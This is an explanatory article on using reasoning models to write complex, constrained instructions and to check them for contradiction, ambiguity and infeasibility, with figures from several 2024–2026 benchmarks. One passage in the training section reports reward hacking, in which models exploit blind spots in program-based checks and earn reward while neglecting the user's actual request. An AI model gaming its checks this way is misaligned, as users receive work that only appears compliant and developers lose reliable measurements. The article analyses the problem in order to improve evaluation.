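# Writing and checking complex instructions with a reasoning model, and the risks of self-generated test data

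## What complex instructions are and where a model enters the pipeline

Instruction following is a language model's ability to meet the requirements in a request, such as a word limit, a layout or a tone. Developers use large collections of requests to train and measure this ability. Demanding requests are scarce, so developers often start from simple ones and ask a strong model to add requirements. They then ask a model to check that the result is reasonable, unambiguous and consistent. In 2025 and 2026 the strong model has often been a reasoning model, which is a language model that has learned to work through a problem at length before it answers.

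A seed instruction is a simple request, usually from a real user or a public dataset, such as "Write a note inviting my neighbours to a barbecue on Saturday." A constraint is a single requirement on the answer, such as "keep it under 80 words", "ask for a reply by Thursday", "use no exclamation marks" or "sound warm". Adding these four constraints to the seed makes it a complex instruction, and even a charming note fails it if it doesn't ask for a reply by Thursday. To score the note, a developer needs a checklist, which lists the constraints separately, usually as yes-or-no questions. A short program can count the words and look for exclamation marks, but checking for warmth requires a reader, usually a model that scores answers, called a judge.

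Constraints can also depend on one another. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) named the main ways of combining them in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, and later projects have reused these composition types. The four constraints on the barbecue note all apply at once, so they form an And. "Write the note, then cut it down to a text message" is a Chain, because the second task works on the output of the first. "If the forecast below says rain, name the garage as the venue; otherwise name the garden" is a Selection. A Selection has several branches, each with its own expected output, and the condition determines which one is correct. The types can also nest, as when one condition sits inside another. Conditions make an instruction harder to check as well as to answer, because anyone who misreads the forecast will mark the correct venue wrong.

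### Why developers want many of them

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a relatively simple test made up of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. At the time, GPT-4 met every constraint on 76.9% of the prompts. Frontier models now score near perfect, according to *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), but this doesn't mean they have mastered instruction following. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that IFEval scores can drop by up to 61.8% when someone rewords or reorders the prompts.

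Models start failing again when instructions contain more constraints. On the program-checked half of their own benchmark, Xu and colleagues found that the average model passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The share of individual constraints that models met stayed roughly flat, so the pass rate fell because models had to meet every constraint at once. The pass rate was low even with one constraint because each constraint is strict, such as requiring a keyword at an exact word position.

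Ordinary users write few complex instructions. Wen, Ke and colleagues sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a chat service with more than a million daily users. The everyday ones had simple structures, while the professional ones included conditions and nesting. Software is an even better source. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, collected 57,640 prompts that programmers had built into code on GitHub and counted an average of 2.28 constraints per prompt. About 27% of the prompts had none, nearly 14% had five or more, and the maximum was 155. These figures are approximate because a model did the labelling and made some errors. Still, the common claim that real users rarely write complex instructions fits people who chat better than people who build products. Developers can also collect constraints from real conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026)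 used a model to extract them and kept 1,446 after filtering.

*UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) calls hiring experts to write constraints very expensive and hard to scale. For a test, this seems overstated. Twelve college students built the 1,150 instructions of ComplexBench, the benchmark of Wen, Ke and colleagues, for about $2,800 in labour, or roughly $2.40 per instruction. Cost matters more for training sets. *WizardLM* (2023) reports generating 250,000 instructions, which would have cost about $600,000 at the students' rate. It also says that human-written instructions are mostly easy or moderately difficult, possibly because few annotators are experts and hard instructions are tiring to write.

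### The roles a model can fill

A model can do seven jobs between the seed and the final use of the data. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a test of judges in *IF-RewardBench*, using models for most of these jobs and people to check much of the work. The table covers the part of their dataset that began with simple seeds.

| Role | What it involves | In IF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring seeds | Rating simple requests to choose suitable ones | Models rated difficulty; the easier requests became seeds |
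| Adding constraints (the generator) | Turning a seed into a complex instruction | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model |
| Validating (the validator) | Deciding whether an instruction is fit to use | DeepSeek-R1, then people |
| Writing checklists | Splitting an instruction into separate constraints | Models drafted, people revised |
| Answering | Writing the answers that someone will score | 16 models |
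| Judging | Deciding whether an answer meets each constraint | 22 models under test; people supplied the reference verdicts |
| Supplying training data | Producing instructions or answers from which a model learns | Nobody; the dataset is a test |

DeepSeek models appear in four of these rows. DeepSeek-R1 wrote and validated instructions, a version of it answered 50 of the final 842 instructions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the judges being tested. The overlap probably did little damage here, because only 100 of the 842 instructions came from the synthetic route and no DeepSeek model decided which verdicts counted as correct.

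A role in the pipeline doesn't have to go to a model. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) describes training data in which templates supply 26 types of constraint, fixed rules block contradictory pairs, and small programs check the answers. The data are cheap to produce and reproducible, but code must be able to verify every constraint, which excludes instructions such as "sound warm".

### History, 2022 to 2024

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 hand-written tasks, had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 instructions with answers, and then trained GPT-3 on them. Simple filters checked length, keywords and similarity. When one of the researchers inspected 200 samples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the samples were valid in every part. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which rewrites an instruction over several rounds and has "add constraints"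 among its operations. ChatGPT rewrote the instructions, decided whether each rewrite added anything, and wrote the answers. Another filter dropped an instruction if the answer was short and contained the word "sorry". People did more of the work on test sets. For IFEval, Zhou and colleagues used a model to remove illogical prompts and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited the prompts one by one. For ComplexBench (2024), students wrote instructions from reference examples and validated one another's work, while GPT-4 only helped match the examples to writing assignments. *CFBench* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches by having models propose instructions and answers and professional annotators revise them. GPT-4o then scored the tested models against checklists.

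### What changed with reasoning models

From 2025 on, developers had strong reasoning models write complex instructions and decide whether they made sense, two jobs that people had mostly done themselves when building tests. The criteria for a sensible instruction hardly changed. In 2024, the human validators of ComplexBench had to confirm that an instruction was easy to understand, unambiguous and realistic, with at least one reasonable answer. For the synthetic part of their dataset, Wen, Niu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to make sure its own instructions were reasonable, unambiguous and logically consistent, and people checked them afterwards.

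Other projects made similar choices. *CCR-Bench* (2026) used Gemini-2.5-Pro to combine two to six constraints in each of 64 instructions. The UTU Team, in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), had models expand seeds from two public datasets into instructions, answer those instructions and then double-check them. The team added the double-check because nonsensical instructions, such as a demand for a very short answer in four sections, had survived earlier filters. It listed seven typical faults and wrote prompts that asked a model to look for them.

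Using one model in several roles dates back to *Self-Instruct*, in which GPT-3 wrote instructions, answered them and was then trained on the results. More recently, this practice has spread to building tests, which are meant to give measurements that people can trust.

### Training a model, testing a model, testing a judge

The same complex instruction can serve three purposes, and a flaw in it does different damage in each.

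Models can learn from training data that contains a good deal of random error. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-3's score on a standard set of unseen tasks by 33 points with the *Self-Instruct* samples, although barely half of them were fully valid. Systematic error is more dangerous, because the model learns it. The UTU Team used verdicts from programs and a judge to reward its models during training, so a model can exploit any blind spot in those checks. *LIFT* (2026) reports this kind of reward hacking with two existing sets of program-checked constraints. Their scores don't measure the main task, so a model can earn the reward while neglecting what the user asked for. Training data can also distort later tests, since a judge may favour models that learned from its own output, a bias called preference leakage.

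When developers use the instructions to test models, faulty ones can distort the scores and the ranking. An instruction that no answer can satisfy lowers every model's score without changing the ranking. The ranking does change if an instruction happens to suit one model's habits, and nobody can see this from the scores. Both faults matter more in small tests. In a set of 64 instructions, like the one in *CCR-Bench*, each instruction accounts for about 1.6 percentage points of the pass rate.

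Testing a judge is the most demanding use, because the developer must know the right verdict on every constraint beforehand. If careful readers disagree about whether an answer meets the constraint "sound warm", the test will mark some judges wrong for a defensible opinion. Wen, Niu and colleagues had two people verify each claim that one answer was better than another, and kept only the claims that both agreed were correct. This removed more than a quarter of them. They put the cost of the whole dataset at about $15,000, several times the labour cost of ComplexBench, although their dataset has fewer instructions.

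A test of judges also needs enough answers that fail. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) labels answers constraint by constraint, and in its easy portion 120 of the 131 correct verdicts are "yes", so a judge that approved everything would be right about 92% of the time. In the complex portion the same judge would be right about 76% of the time, so the harder instructions make this flaw easier to detect.

For the half of *ComplexIF* that covers matters such as tone and audience, Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the user turns and checklists, and generate the trial answers that decided which tasks to keep. Opus 4.6 was also one of the three judges, and it came first among the 14 models tested. Its lead does not seem to come from grading its own answers leniently, since all three judges ranked the models almost identically. But changing the judge would not remove any advantage from the task selection,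 which kept only tasks that Opus 4.6 solved at least once in up to eight attempts. The published rankings cannot show whether Opus 4.6 led because it is the best of the 14 at following such instructions or because the test's construction favored it.

This is the problem of circularity, where a check or score depends on the model whose work it should test. What is lost when one model fills several roles, and which combinations of roles cause the greatest loss? How much of that loss can a different model, a program or a person recover?

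## Adding constraints to seed instructions

The generator determines what an instruction requires, so this is the first step at which one model's habits can shape a whole dataset. Later steps can only keep, repair or discard what it wrote. Projects differ mainly in how much they leave to the model. At one extreme, a program picks constraints from a list and pastes them after the request. At the other, a strong model receives a request and a general brief, then chooses and writes the constraints itself. The synthetic part of IF-RewardBench falls in between, with the kinds of constraint chosen at random and a reasoning model turning them into text.

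### The IF-RewardBench recipe

Wen and colleagues took their seeds from a large online chat service. They had models rate the difficulty of each request and kept the easier ones, because constraints are easier to add to a simple request. Easy seeds also make failures easier to interpret. Any current model can write a notice about a broken lift, so if it fails on a complex version of that request, the constraints are the likely cause. If a model fails on a hard question about tax law, it may not know the law. The team built only single requests this way because they found realistic user behaviour over several turns too hard to simulate.

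For each seed, the team then drew 2 to 5 kinds of constraint at random from a list of 54. The list is divided into seven broad categories, which the table illustrates using a notice about a broken lift.

| Category | What it governs | Example for a lift notice |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Counts of words, sentences, paragraphs or items | "Use no more than 50 words" |
| Format | Layout and structure | "Put the heading on its own line" |
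| Content | What the answer includes or leaves out | "Mention the rear staircase" |
| Linguistic | Language, grammar, vocabulary, rhetorical devices | "Write it in English, then in Polish" |
| Style | Tone, genre, point of view | "Sound apologetic" |
| Situation | A role or setting to adopt | "Write as the caretaker of a retirement home" |
| Action | A behaviour or operation to carry out | "Ask for the repair date if it is missing" |

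A random draw stops the generator from overusing a few kinds of constraint, such as word limits, but it probably gives rare kinds more weight than people do. *CCR-Bench* clustered the constraints that a model had extracted from public instruction datasets, and six types accounted for more than 90% of them. The draw also doesn't depend on the seed, so it may pair the lift notice with a rhyme scheme. The generator then has to write a strange instruction or ignore the draw.

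The list can come from other lists or from users. Wen and colleagues merged categories from several earlier projects. For CFBench, Zhang and colleagues narrowed several million instructions from online logs and standard language tasks to 30,000. Models extracted more than 5,000 distinct constraints from these. Experts then removed the unreasonable ones and sorted the rest into 10 categories. One category is "contradictory constraints", which the team found to be common in online logs and easy to overlook, so a pipeline that removes every contradiction produces requests that are more consistent than those real people write.

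Wen and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 to add constraints from the drawn categories to the seed instruction and to combine them in specified ways. The same model then validated the results.

The paper does not include the prompts for adding constraints or validating the result, though its appendix gives those for scoring instructions, splitting them into checklists and judging answers. Readers can follow the general method, but they can't tell whether DeepSeek-R1 could reject a category that didn't suit the seed, or whether it was instructed to preserve the original request.

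### How constraints combine

Wen and colleagues adapted the composition types of ComplexBench: And, Chain, Selection, their nested forms, and Single, which is one constraint on its own. In their example of a Chain, the answer must give the year Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, then describe the background, then summarise the painting's impact. None of these tasks uses the result of an earlier one, so this Chain only fixes the order. The UTU Team's *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* defines a Chain more strictly, with each response serving as context for the next task. A strict Chain is harder because an early mistake can spoil every later response.

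Wen and colleagues illustrate a Selection with an instruction to describe a painting, the *Mona Lisa*, in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting contains no animal, so the correct answer is in Chinese, and the rule about English should not affect the score. The UTU Team calls the constraints that apply "active" and rewards a model only for meeting those. Someone therefore has to check whether the condition holds before scoring an answer.

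One nested instruction in IF-RewardBench asks for the sentiment of a customer's comment. If the comment is positive, the answer must identify the products it mentions. If it is negative, the answer must analyse the reasons, and the next step depends on whether those reasons concern the products.

### One instruction from start to finish

Suppose the seed is "Write a notice telling residents that the lift is out of service", and the draw produces a length limit, a layout rule and a piece of required content. A prompt in the spirit of the IF-RewardBench recipe could read:

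> Rewrite the request "Write a notice telling residents that the lift is out of service" as one harder request by adding three constraints: a limit on length (Numerical), a rule about layout (Format) and something the notice must include (Content). The first two constraints apply together (And). The third depends on a condition with two branches (Selection), which must call for different things so that no answer can satisfy both. Supply the facts a writer needs to tell which branch applies. Keep the notice as the main task, and use only constraints that a building manager might really set. After the new request, list the constraints that apply as yes-or-no questions.

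A good result would be:

> Write a notice telling residents that the lift is out of service. Use no more than 50 words, including the heading, and put the heading on its own line in capital letters. If the lift will be out of service for more than 24 hours, end with the caretaker's phone number, so that people who can't manage the stairs can get help. Otherwise, end with the time when the lift will be working again. The lift stopped at 9 am on Monday, and the engineer expects to finish at noon on Wednesday. The caretaker's number is 555 0142.

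The checklist would have four questions:

1. Does the text tell residents that the lift is out of service?
2. Does it have 50 words or fewer, including the heading?
3. Is the heading on its own line, in capital letters?
4. Does it end with the caretaker's phone number?

From Monday at 9 am to Wednesday at noon is 51 hours, so the first branch applies and the second doesn't appear on the checklist. This notice would pass:

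> LIFT OUT OF SERVICE
>
> The lift is out of service until about noon on Wednesday. Please use the stairs. If you need help getting up or down, call the caretaker on 555 0142.

The prompt has to state the facts about the repair. Without them, nobody could tell which branch applies, and a model might reasonably write both endings or ask a question. The branches also have to exclude each other. If they only told the writer to "include" the phone number or "include" the time, a notice with both would pass, even if the model hadn't used the dates. A text can have only one ending, so specifying the ending tests whether the model worked out which branch applies.

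The generator could make the instruction nested by putting a second condition inside the first branch: if the building has another lift, end with directions to it, and if not, end with the phone number. The request would then need another fact, and the generator would have another chance to make a mistake.

### Other ways to add constraints

*MDP-GRPO* adds constraints entirely with a program. The program draws from its 26 types of constraint, fills in blanks such as a forbidden word or a number, drops any constraint that conflicts with an earlier choice, and appends the rest to the seed in ordinary sentences. The researchers used it to make 3,000 training prompts, each with 1 to 6 constraints and most often 3 to 5.

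Models' preferences don't influence which constraints are chosen. But the constraints have little connection to the request, and they all apply at once, so the instructions contain no branches. Requiring a program to check every constraint also rules out some constraints on length and formatting, as well as those on tone. Wen and colleagues give the example "Generate 10 titles, each no more than 8 words". A program can easily count words, but it must first find the titles in the model's response. Another of their examples requires every adjective that expresses a feeling to be in bold. A program can find the bold text but can't reliably tell which adjectives express a feeling.

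The UTU Team used both templates and a model to add constraints to seed instructions. It selected 39,000 seeds from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and Alpaca, a public set of instructions. A tagging model labelled each seed by topic, and the team kept those on topics that suit added constraints, such as creative work and information processing. For constraints that code can check, the team used the 25 types from IFEval and allowed 210 combinations. A program filled most of the blanks in the templates at random. A model suggested keywords that fitted the request, so that an instruction to write a lift notice would not require the word "volcano", for example.

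For matters such as style, the team reversed the usual order and wrote the checklist before the instruction. It gave DeepSeek-V3 a seed and an existing complex instruction that was already split into parts, each with a scoring question. For each part, the model wrote a matching new part and a new question. In a second prompt, the team told it to merge the new parts into a single request without adding or changing anything.

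This spares the team from extracting the constraints from a finished text, where it could miss some. But if the merged request loses a part, the scoring question for that part remains, and a judge will penalise answers for ignoring something that is not in the request. The prompt also limits variety by requiring the same number of parts as in the example, so new instructions are structured like old ones. Fewer than 10% of the instructions and their answers passed the quality checks, leaving about 13,000.

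In *ImpRIF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built the logic of a constraint before putting it into words. They prepared 168 factual questions with objective answers, 14 kinds of condition and the four operations of arithmetic, which can apply to 21 features of a text, such as its paragraphs, sentences or keywords. A model links randomly drawn pieces in a reasoning graph, a diagram whose arrows show which steps need the results of others. It then writes the whole graph as one constraint, leaving out the intermediate answers. For example, the number of sentences must be within one of N, where N is the number of Galilean moons of Jupiter. The reader has to know that there are four moons and work out that the text must have three to five sentences.

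One model then checks that each constraint is logical and grammatical. Another writes a Python program to test whether an answer meets it, and the team runs that program on sample answers to make sure it works. Next, the team prompts a model to select, from several constraints, as many as it can combine without contradiction, up to a set number, and then attaches a user's question. This produced 22,280 training and test samples, including conversations in which new constraints arrive turn by turn. The graph lets the team control how much reasoning each constraint requires. It also supplies a worked solution from which a model can learn, which no other method described here provides.

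*CCR-Bench* gave the generator the most freedom and chose its seeds in the opposite way to Wen and colleagues. Since current models handle simple instructions almost perfectly, it kept only requests that a model had rated above 8 out of 10 for quality and "high" for difficulty, which left 80. Gemini 2.5 Pro then added constraints on format, logic, content and context, which the researchers had picked because they are common in practice and models often fail them. Experts reviewed and refined the results to produce the final 64.

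This approach can produce requirements in which format and content depend on each other, which a list of independent templates rarely does. The instructions are hard, and the best of nine model configurations met every constraint only 16.6% of the time, although all nine met between 63% and 78% of the individual constraints. When the seeds are difficult, however, the scores don't show whether a model struggled with the constraints or with the underlying task. The method also relies on experts reading every instruction, which is feasible for 64 but would be very expensive for 13,000.

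Templates seem to be the best choice for training a model to obey strict rules, because they take few resources and their checks are more dependable than a judge's opinion. A test that should resemble real use needs constraints that suit each request, and so far this has required a model to write them and people to read the results. The UTU Team's approach suits large training sets that include constraints on style, as long as the developer can accept discarding nine out of ten instructions.

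### How the step fails

Many of the added constraints are ones no user would set. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks how to speed up real-time tasks in an embedded system (a computer built into a machine). The total number of punctuation marks in the answer must be a multiple of the number of sentences, which depends on Jupiter's moons, and the number of paragraphs must not exceed the number of pawns a chess player starts with. Such constraints may still be useful for training, since the team wants models to learn to work through hidden steps. As a test, the example would be misleading, because a model could fail it and still serve engineers well.

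The same example contains a redundant constraint. It limits the answer to eight paragraphs, but another rule already limits it to five sentences, which can't make more than five paragraphs. One of the UTU Team's printed examples has a similar flaw, since it requires about 200 words and also at least three sentences. Such constraints make an instruction look more complex than it is, and they raise the share of constraints that every model meets.

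Sharma and colleagues detected many of them by having GPT-4.1 Mini answer the basic request without seeing the constraints, then checking which constraints the answer happened to meet. Depending on the type of text, the answers met 19% to 30% of the constraints in their ordinary set and 53% to 61% in a set they had made general on purpose. The capital-letters rule for the lift notice might well fail this check, since many notices have a heading in capitals anyway. A generator could replace that rule with "use exactly three bullet points".

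The check misses constraints that are redundant only in combination with others. An ordinary answer about embedded systems could easily run to more than eight paragraphs, so the limit based on chess pawns would look useful, even though the limit on sentences makes it redundant. Finding this kind of overlap requires comparing the constraints with one another.

Added constraints can also obscure the original request. When the UTU Team reviewed its output, it found some instructions so complicated that their core demand was unclear, and suspected that the model had dropped critical information while merging the parts. The team's printed instruction that asks for about 200 words and at least three sentences has this problem too. The user must explain why schools should teach coding, refer to the programming tool Scratch, and produce a game as the final product, but the added constraints forbid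 the word "game" and require exactly four bullet points. All the original words remain, but it is no longer clear what a good answer would look like.

A checklist offers some protection if it includes the basic task. Wen and colleagues count the task itself as a constraint, as in the first question for the lift notice. But a text that meets every rule about length and layout without mentioning the lift would still score three out of four. A stricter scorer could give no credit to an answer that fails the basic task.

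### Constraints that an answer can meet by copying

A constraint can also give away too much of the answer. Sharma and colleagues studied this problem in UNSPECIFIC (August 2026). In the method they looked at, a model reads a finished article and writes the instruction that might have produced it. Developers like this method because the article proves that at least one answer can satisfy the whole instruction. When they add constraints to a seed, they have no such proof, and checking for consistency becomes harder as the instruction grows.

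The weakness is that the generator tends to copy details straight from the article. One news story in the study reported that the Alaska Association of Student Government had organised a protest, and the resulting constraint required the writer to identify it as the organiser. A model can meet this constraint by repeating the name, and few users would know such a detail before they had the article. The generator used the name even though its prompt included an instruction to avoid proper nouns.

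To fix this, the team first finds a second article that is similar to the original but not a near-duplicate, and asks for constraints that both articles satisfy. This removes details that appear in only one of them. For example, the constraint about the protest became a request to describe the organisational efforts, including the involvement of "student government or community groups". Second, because general constraints are often too easy, the team replaces those that GPT-4.1 Mini's uninformed answer already met.

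To measure copying, the team shortened each answer to a quarter of its length and checked which constraints the summary still met. Shortening should preserve requirements that are central to the article and remove phrases added only to satisfy the judge. The main experiment used 25 news-writing tasks with 39 constraints each, and Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Two annotators also compared the constraints with human-written ones for the same tasks and chose the set that seemed more natural.

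| Constraints from | GPT-5 Mini: met in article | GPT-5 Mini: met in summary | Llama-3 8B: met in article | Llama-3 8B: met in summary | More natural: model's / people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 89.7% | 48.4% | 50.7% | 15.2% | 36% / 59% |
| Two articles | 95.1% | 65.7% | 57.9% | 27.7% | 46% / 40% |
| Two articles, all made harder | 71.8% | 41.0% | 27.6% | 8.2% | 49% / 48% |
| Two articles, easy ones replaced | 78.2% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 10.6% | 48% / 41% |

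Using two articles made the constraints seem more natural but also easier. Replacing the easy ones then made the constraints harder than they had been originally. The gain in naturalness is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the two annotators each made only 100 comparisons across the four methods and agreed on 60% of them.

The evidence on copying is weaker than it looks in the table. With one article, 54% of the constraints that GPT-5 Mini met were still met in the summary, compared with 59% with the full method. For Llama-3 8B, the share fell from 30% to 28%. Length also explains much of the drop from article to summary. In a separate run with the full method, GPT-5 Mini met 80.8% of the constraints in a news article of about 500 words and 38.5% in the summary. When the team had it write a 125-word article directly, which left about three words for each constraint, it met only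 41.5%.

The difference between a summary and an article written short from the start is a fairer measure of superficial compliance. For GPT-5 Mini on news, the difference was about 8 percentage points with constraints from one article and 3 points with constraints from two, so the method seems to help that model. For Llama-3 8B, it was more than 14 points in both cases.

Copying can still affect which model looks best. The finished benchmark covers news, stories and blogs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 85.2% of the benchmark's more general news constraints in the full article, ahead of GPT-5 Mini at 78.5%. In the summaries, GPT-5 Mini led with 36.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 22.7%.

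The same problem can arise when a generator adds constraints to a seed. The UTU Team found cases where the instruction already contained much of the preferred answer, and filtered them out. Copying is sometimes appropriate, as when a building manager supplies the caretaker's phone number and wants exactly that number on the notice. It is a fault when the constraint should test whether the model can write something but already supplies the text, as in "include the sentence 'We apologise for any inconvenience caused by the broken lift'". One way to tell the difference is to ask whether two quite different notices could both meet the constraint.

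Sharma and colleagues replaced only the easy constraints, and they warn that a small number of the resulting constraints may contradict one another.

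## Checking instructions for contradiction, ambiguity and infeasibility

A generator that adds several constraints to a request will sometimes make the request impossible to answer, or its answers impossible to score fairly. The validator has to find these requests before they reach a training set or a test. If the validator is a reasoning model, the developer has to tell it which faults to look for.

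### What counts as a fault

The request for a notice about a broken lift can go wrong in at least five ways.

| Fault | Flawed version of the request | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "Use no more than 50 words, in three paragraphs of at least 20 words each" | Three such paragraphs need 60 words |
| Ambiguity | "Keep it brief" | Readers will disagree about whether 70 words is brief |
| Infeasibility | "End with the caretaker's phone number", when the request gives no number | The writer can only invent one |
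| Nonsense | "Put the heading in the past tense of the lift" | The words mean nothing together |
| A task outside a text model's reach | "Tape the notice to the lift door on every floor" | A person could do this, but a model that only produces text can't |

Some contradictions are much easier to see than others. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested models on combinations of instructions that provably have no solution. Some pairs always conflict, such as requiring digits and banning them. Others conflict only for certain values. For example, a three-sentence answer can hold an acrostic on a three-letter word but not on a five-letter one. A fixed list of incompatible constraint types will catch the conflict over digits, but it will either miss the impossible acrostic or also ban acrostics that would fit.

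Conditions can also make contradictions hard to spot. Suppose the lift notice must contain no digits. This contradicts the branch that requires the notice to end with a phone number, but not a branch that requires it to end with an apology. To check whether the instruction is usable, the validator must first work out from the repair dates which branch applies.

Ambiguity usually harms scoring more than answering. Any competent writer can write a brief notice when asked, but two judges may disagree about whether it is brief enough to pass. Even a numerical limit can be ambiguous. "No more than 50 words" doesn't specify whether the heading counts, so the good version of the lift instruction did.

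Developers distinguish these faults differently. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treated "150–200 words" combined with "must be brief" as an ambiguous conflict, and their annotators rewrote such cases. The UTU Team's *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* was stricter. It faulted a request for a very short answer in four sections, although four one-line sections would satisfy it. A validator that copies this example will reject some instructions that are demanding but possible to follow.

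Some contradictions are deliberate. About a fifth of the system-prompt instructions in IF-RewardBench come from IHEval, a test in which a developer's standing instructions often conflict with the user's request and should take priority. Yang and colleagues added conflicting requests to the last turn of some conversations to test whether models would detect them. A validator that doesn't account for the priority rule or the purpose of the conflict would discard these items.

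### How developers prompt validators

The shortest prompt, which Yang and colleagues used in ImpRIF to check single constraints, allows only "Yes" or "No" as output. It covers logic and grammar but not vagueness or missing information, so "keep it brief" would probably pass. This gap matters less in their pipeline than it would elsewhere, because a program has to check every constraint, and nobody can write a program to check for "brief" without choosing a number.

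The model has to give reasons for its selection under the prompt for combining constraints. Neither prompt includes the user's question. If a user wants ten tips and a constraint allows only five sentences, both checks could miss the problem.

The UTU Team used a longer procedure. DeepSeek-R1 first answered each instruction, and the team discarded any instruction whose answer failed checks by programs or a judge. R1 then reviewed the remaining pairs of instructions and answers using the team's seven fault-finding prompts. Three check the answer for the wrong language, the wrong length or invented facts. The other four check for leaked answers, unsuitable content, unclear instructions, and contradictory or impossible instructions. For each prompt, R1 wrote a short analysis and then marked the pair true, false or not applicable.

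The prompt for impossible instructions covers more than contradiction. Its examples include a request to analyse a text the user didn't supply, a Chinese answer that must contain the letter q five times, and a 5,000-word essay with a limit of 98 words. The prompt for unclear instructions is less well made. In its worked example, a user asks for a translation but supplies no text, and the answer sensibly asks for it. The example's verdict is that the answer is at fault because it contains no translation. The pair is rightly dropped, but a developer who wanted to repair the instruction would have the wrong diagnosis.

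The prompt for DeepSeek-R1's final check in IF-RewardBench is unpublished, but Wen and colleagues published one that they used to grade the quality of their whole collection. Under that prompt, an instruction is high quality if it is consistent, complete and unambiguous, and low quality if it needs a search or another tool, or if its faults are so serious that a reader can't determine what the user wants. The model writes an analysis before it gives the grade.

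This grade depends on whether the user's intent is clear, which suits training data better than a test. For a test, it would be more useful to ask whether two careful readers could disagree about whether an answer meets the constraint. They could with "keep it brief", even though its intent is clear.

### How well models find contradictions

ConInstruct is the most direct measure of how well a validator finds contradictions. He et al. wrote 100 seed instructions for six kinds of task, such as emails, travel plans and reviews. GPT-4o then added six types of constraint to each seed: content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. The expanded instructions averaged 139 words.

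GPT-4o then wrote new constraints, each contradicting an existing one. Six kinds of conflict are between constraints of the same type, and three are between constraints of different types. Two annotators corrected the instructions and conflicts, and a third reviewed the result. The team created 864 faulty instructions by adding one conflicting constraint at a time to the end of an instruction.

The team then tested whether eighteen models could detect instructions with constraints that no answer could satisfy together. The prompt required an explanation followed by "YES" or "NO". For each kind of conflict, it mixed the faulty instructions with the same 100 sound ones and calculated an F1 score.

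F1 combines two measures. Recall is the share of faulty instructions that the validator flags. Precision is the share of flagged instructions that are really faulty. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a validator flags 96 of 100 faulty instructions and 8 of 100 sound ones, its recall is 96% and its precision is 96/104, or 92.3%. Its F1 score, which combines the two, is 94.1%. Low recall or low precision reduces F1, so a validator can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing.

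DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1, at 91.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 87.3%. The table gives R1's results.

| Constraints in conflict | Example | F1 | Conflicts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and content | Include national parks; don't mention them | 93.1% | 94 of 100 |
| Keyword and keyword | Use "like"; avoid "like" | 94.1% | 96 of 100 |
| Phrase and phrase | Two different opening phrases | 93.6% | 95 of 100 |
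| Length and length | Five paragraphs of at least 80 words; at most 300 words | 93.1% | 94 of 100 |
| Format and format | A bulleted list; no bullet points | 88.1% | 85 of 100 |
| Style and style | Formal tone; informal tone | 94.1% | 96 of 100 |
| Keyword and phrase | Avoid "unforgettable"; open with "Embark on an unforgettable journey" | 93.1% | 94 of 100 |
| Phrase and content | Include "Thank you for your business"; express no gratitude | 89.1% | 82 of 94 |
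| Phrase and style | Include "Hey buddy, this is gonna be awesome!"; be formal | 85.3% | 58 of 70 |

The paper gives only the F1 scores, and the counts in the last column are calculated from them. All nine comparisons use the same 100 sound instructions, so if R1 judged each one the same way every time, it raised the same number of false alarms in each comparison. Only a count of eight reproduces all nine scores. R1 therefore caught 794 of the 864 conflicts (92%) and wrongly flagged 8% of the sound instructions.

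By the same calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 852 conflicts, nearly 99%, but wrongly flagged 26 of the 100 sound instructions. Although R1 has the highest F1 score, a developer who mainly wants to keep contradictions out of a small test might prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

R1 averaged 92.7% on conflicts within one type of constraint and 89.2% on conflicts across types. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had a much wider gap, scoring 92.7% and 74.6%. Its lowest score was 60.3%, on conflicts between a keyword and a phrase, perhaps because the forbidden word sits inside a longer quotation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have no real gap. It caught about 99% of the conflicts in both groups, though its F1 was slightly lower across types (86.3% against 87.7%). Two of the cross-type sets contain fewer than 100 conflicts, so false alarms lower its F1 more there.

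### What ConInstruct leaves out

About half of the instructions in each comparison are faulty by design, but a decent generator should produce a much smaller share. With fewer faulty instructions, the validator's precision would be lower, because the same false-alarm rate would make false alarms a larger part of what it flags.

The conflicts are also unusually easy to find. GPT-4o wrote each one to oppose a particular constraint, and the new constraint always comes at the end of the instruction. Annotators then revised any conflict that was open to dispute. By contrast, a generator's accidental contradictions may involve three constraints at once, or a condition that applies only in one branch. The team excluded ambiguous conflicts and left for future work implicit ones, which require common sense or several steps of reasoning. The test also doesn't measure whether a model notices missing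 information, such as a phone number.

The false alarm rates are rough because they come from only 100 sound instructions. Eight false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Some of the alarms may be correct, if the annotators overlooked a real contradiction. R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more than a year old, and newer models probably find explicit contradictions more reliably.

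### Newer tests of ambiguity and infeasibility

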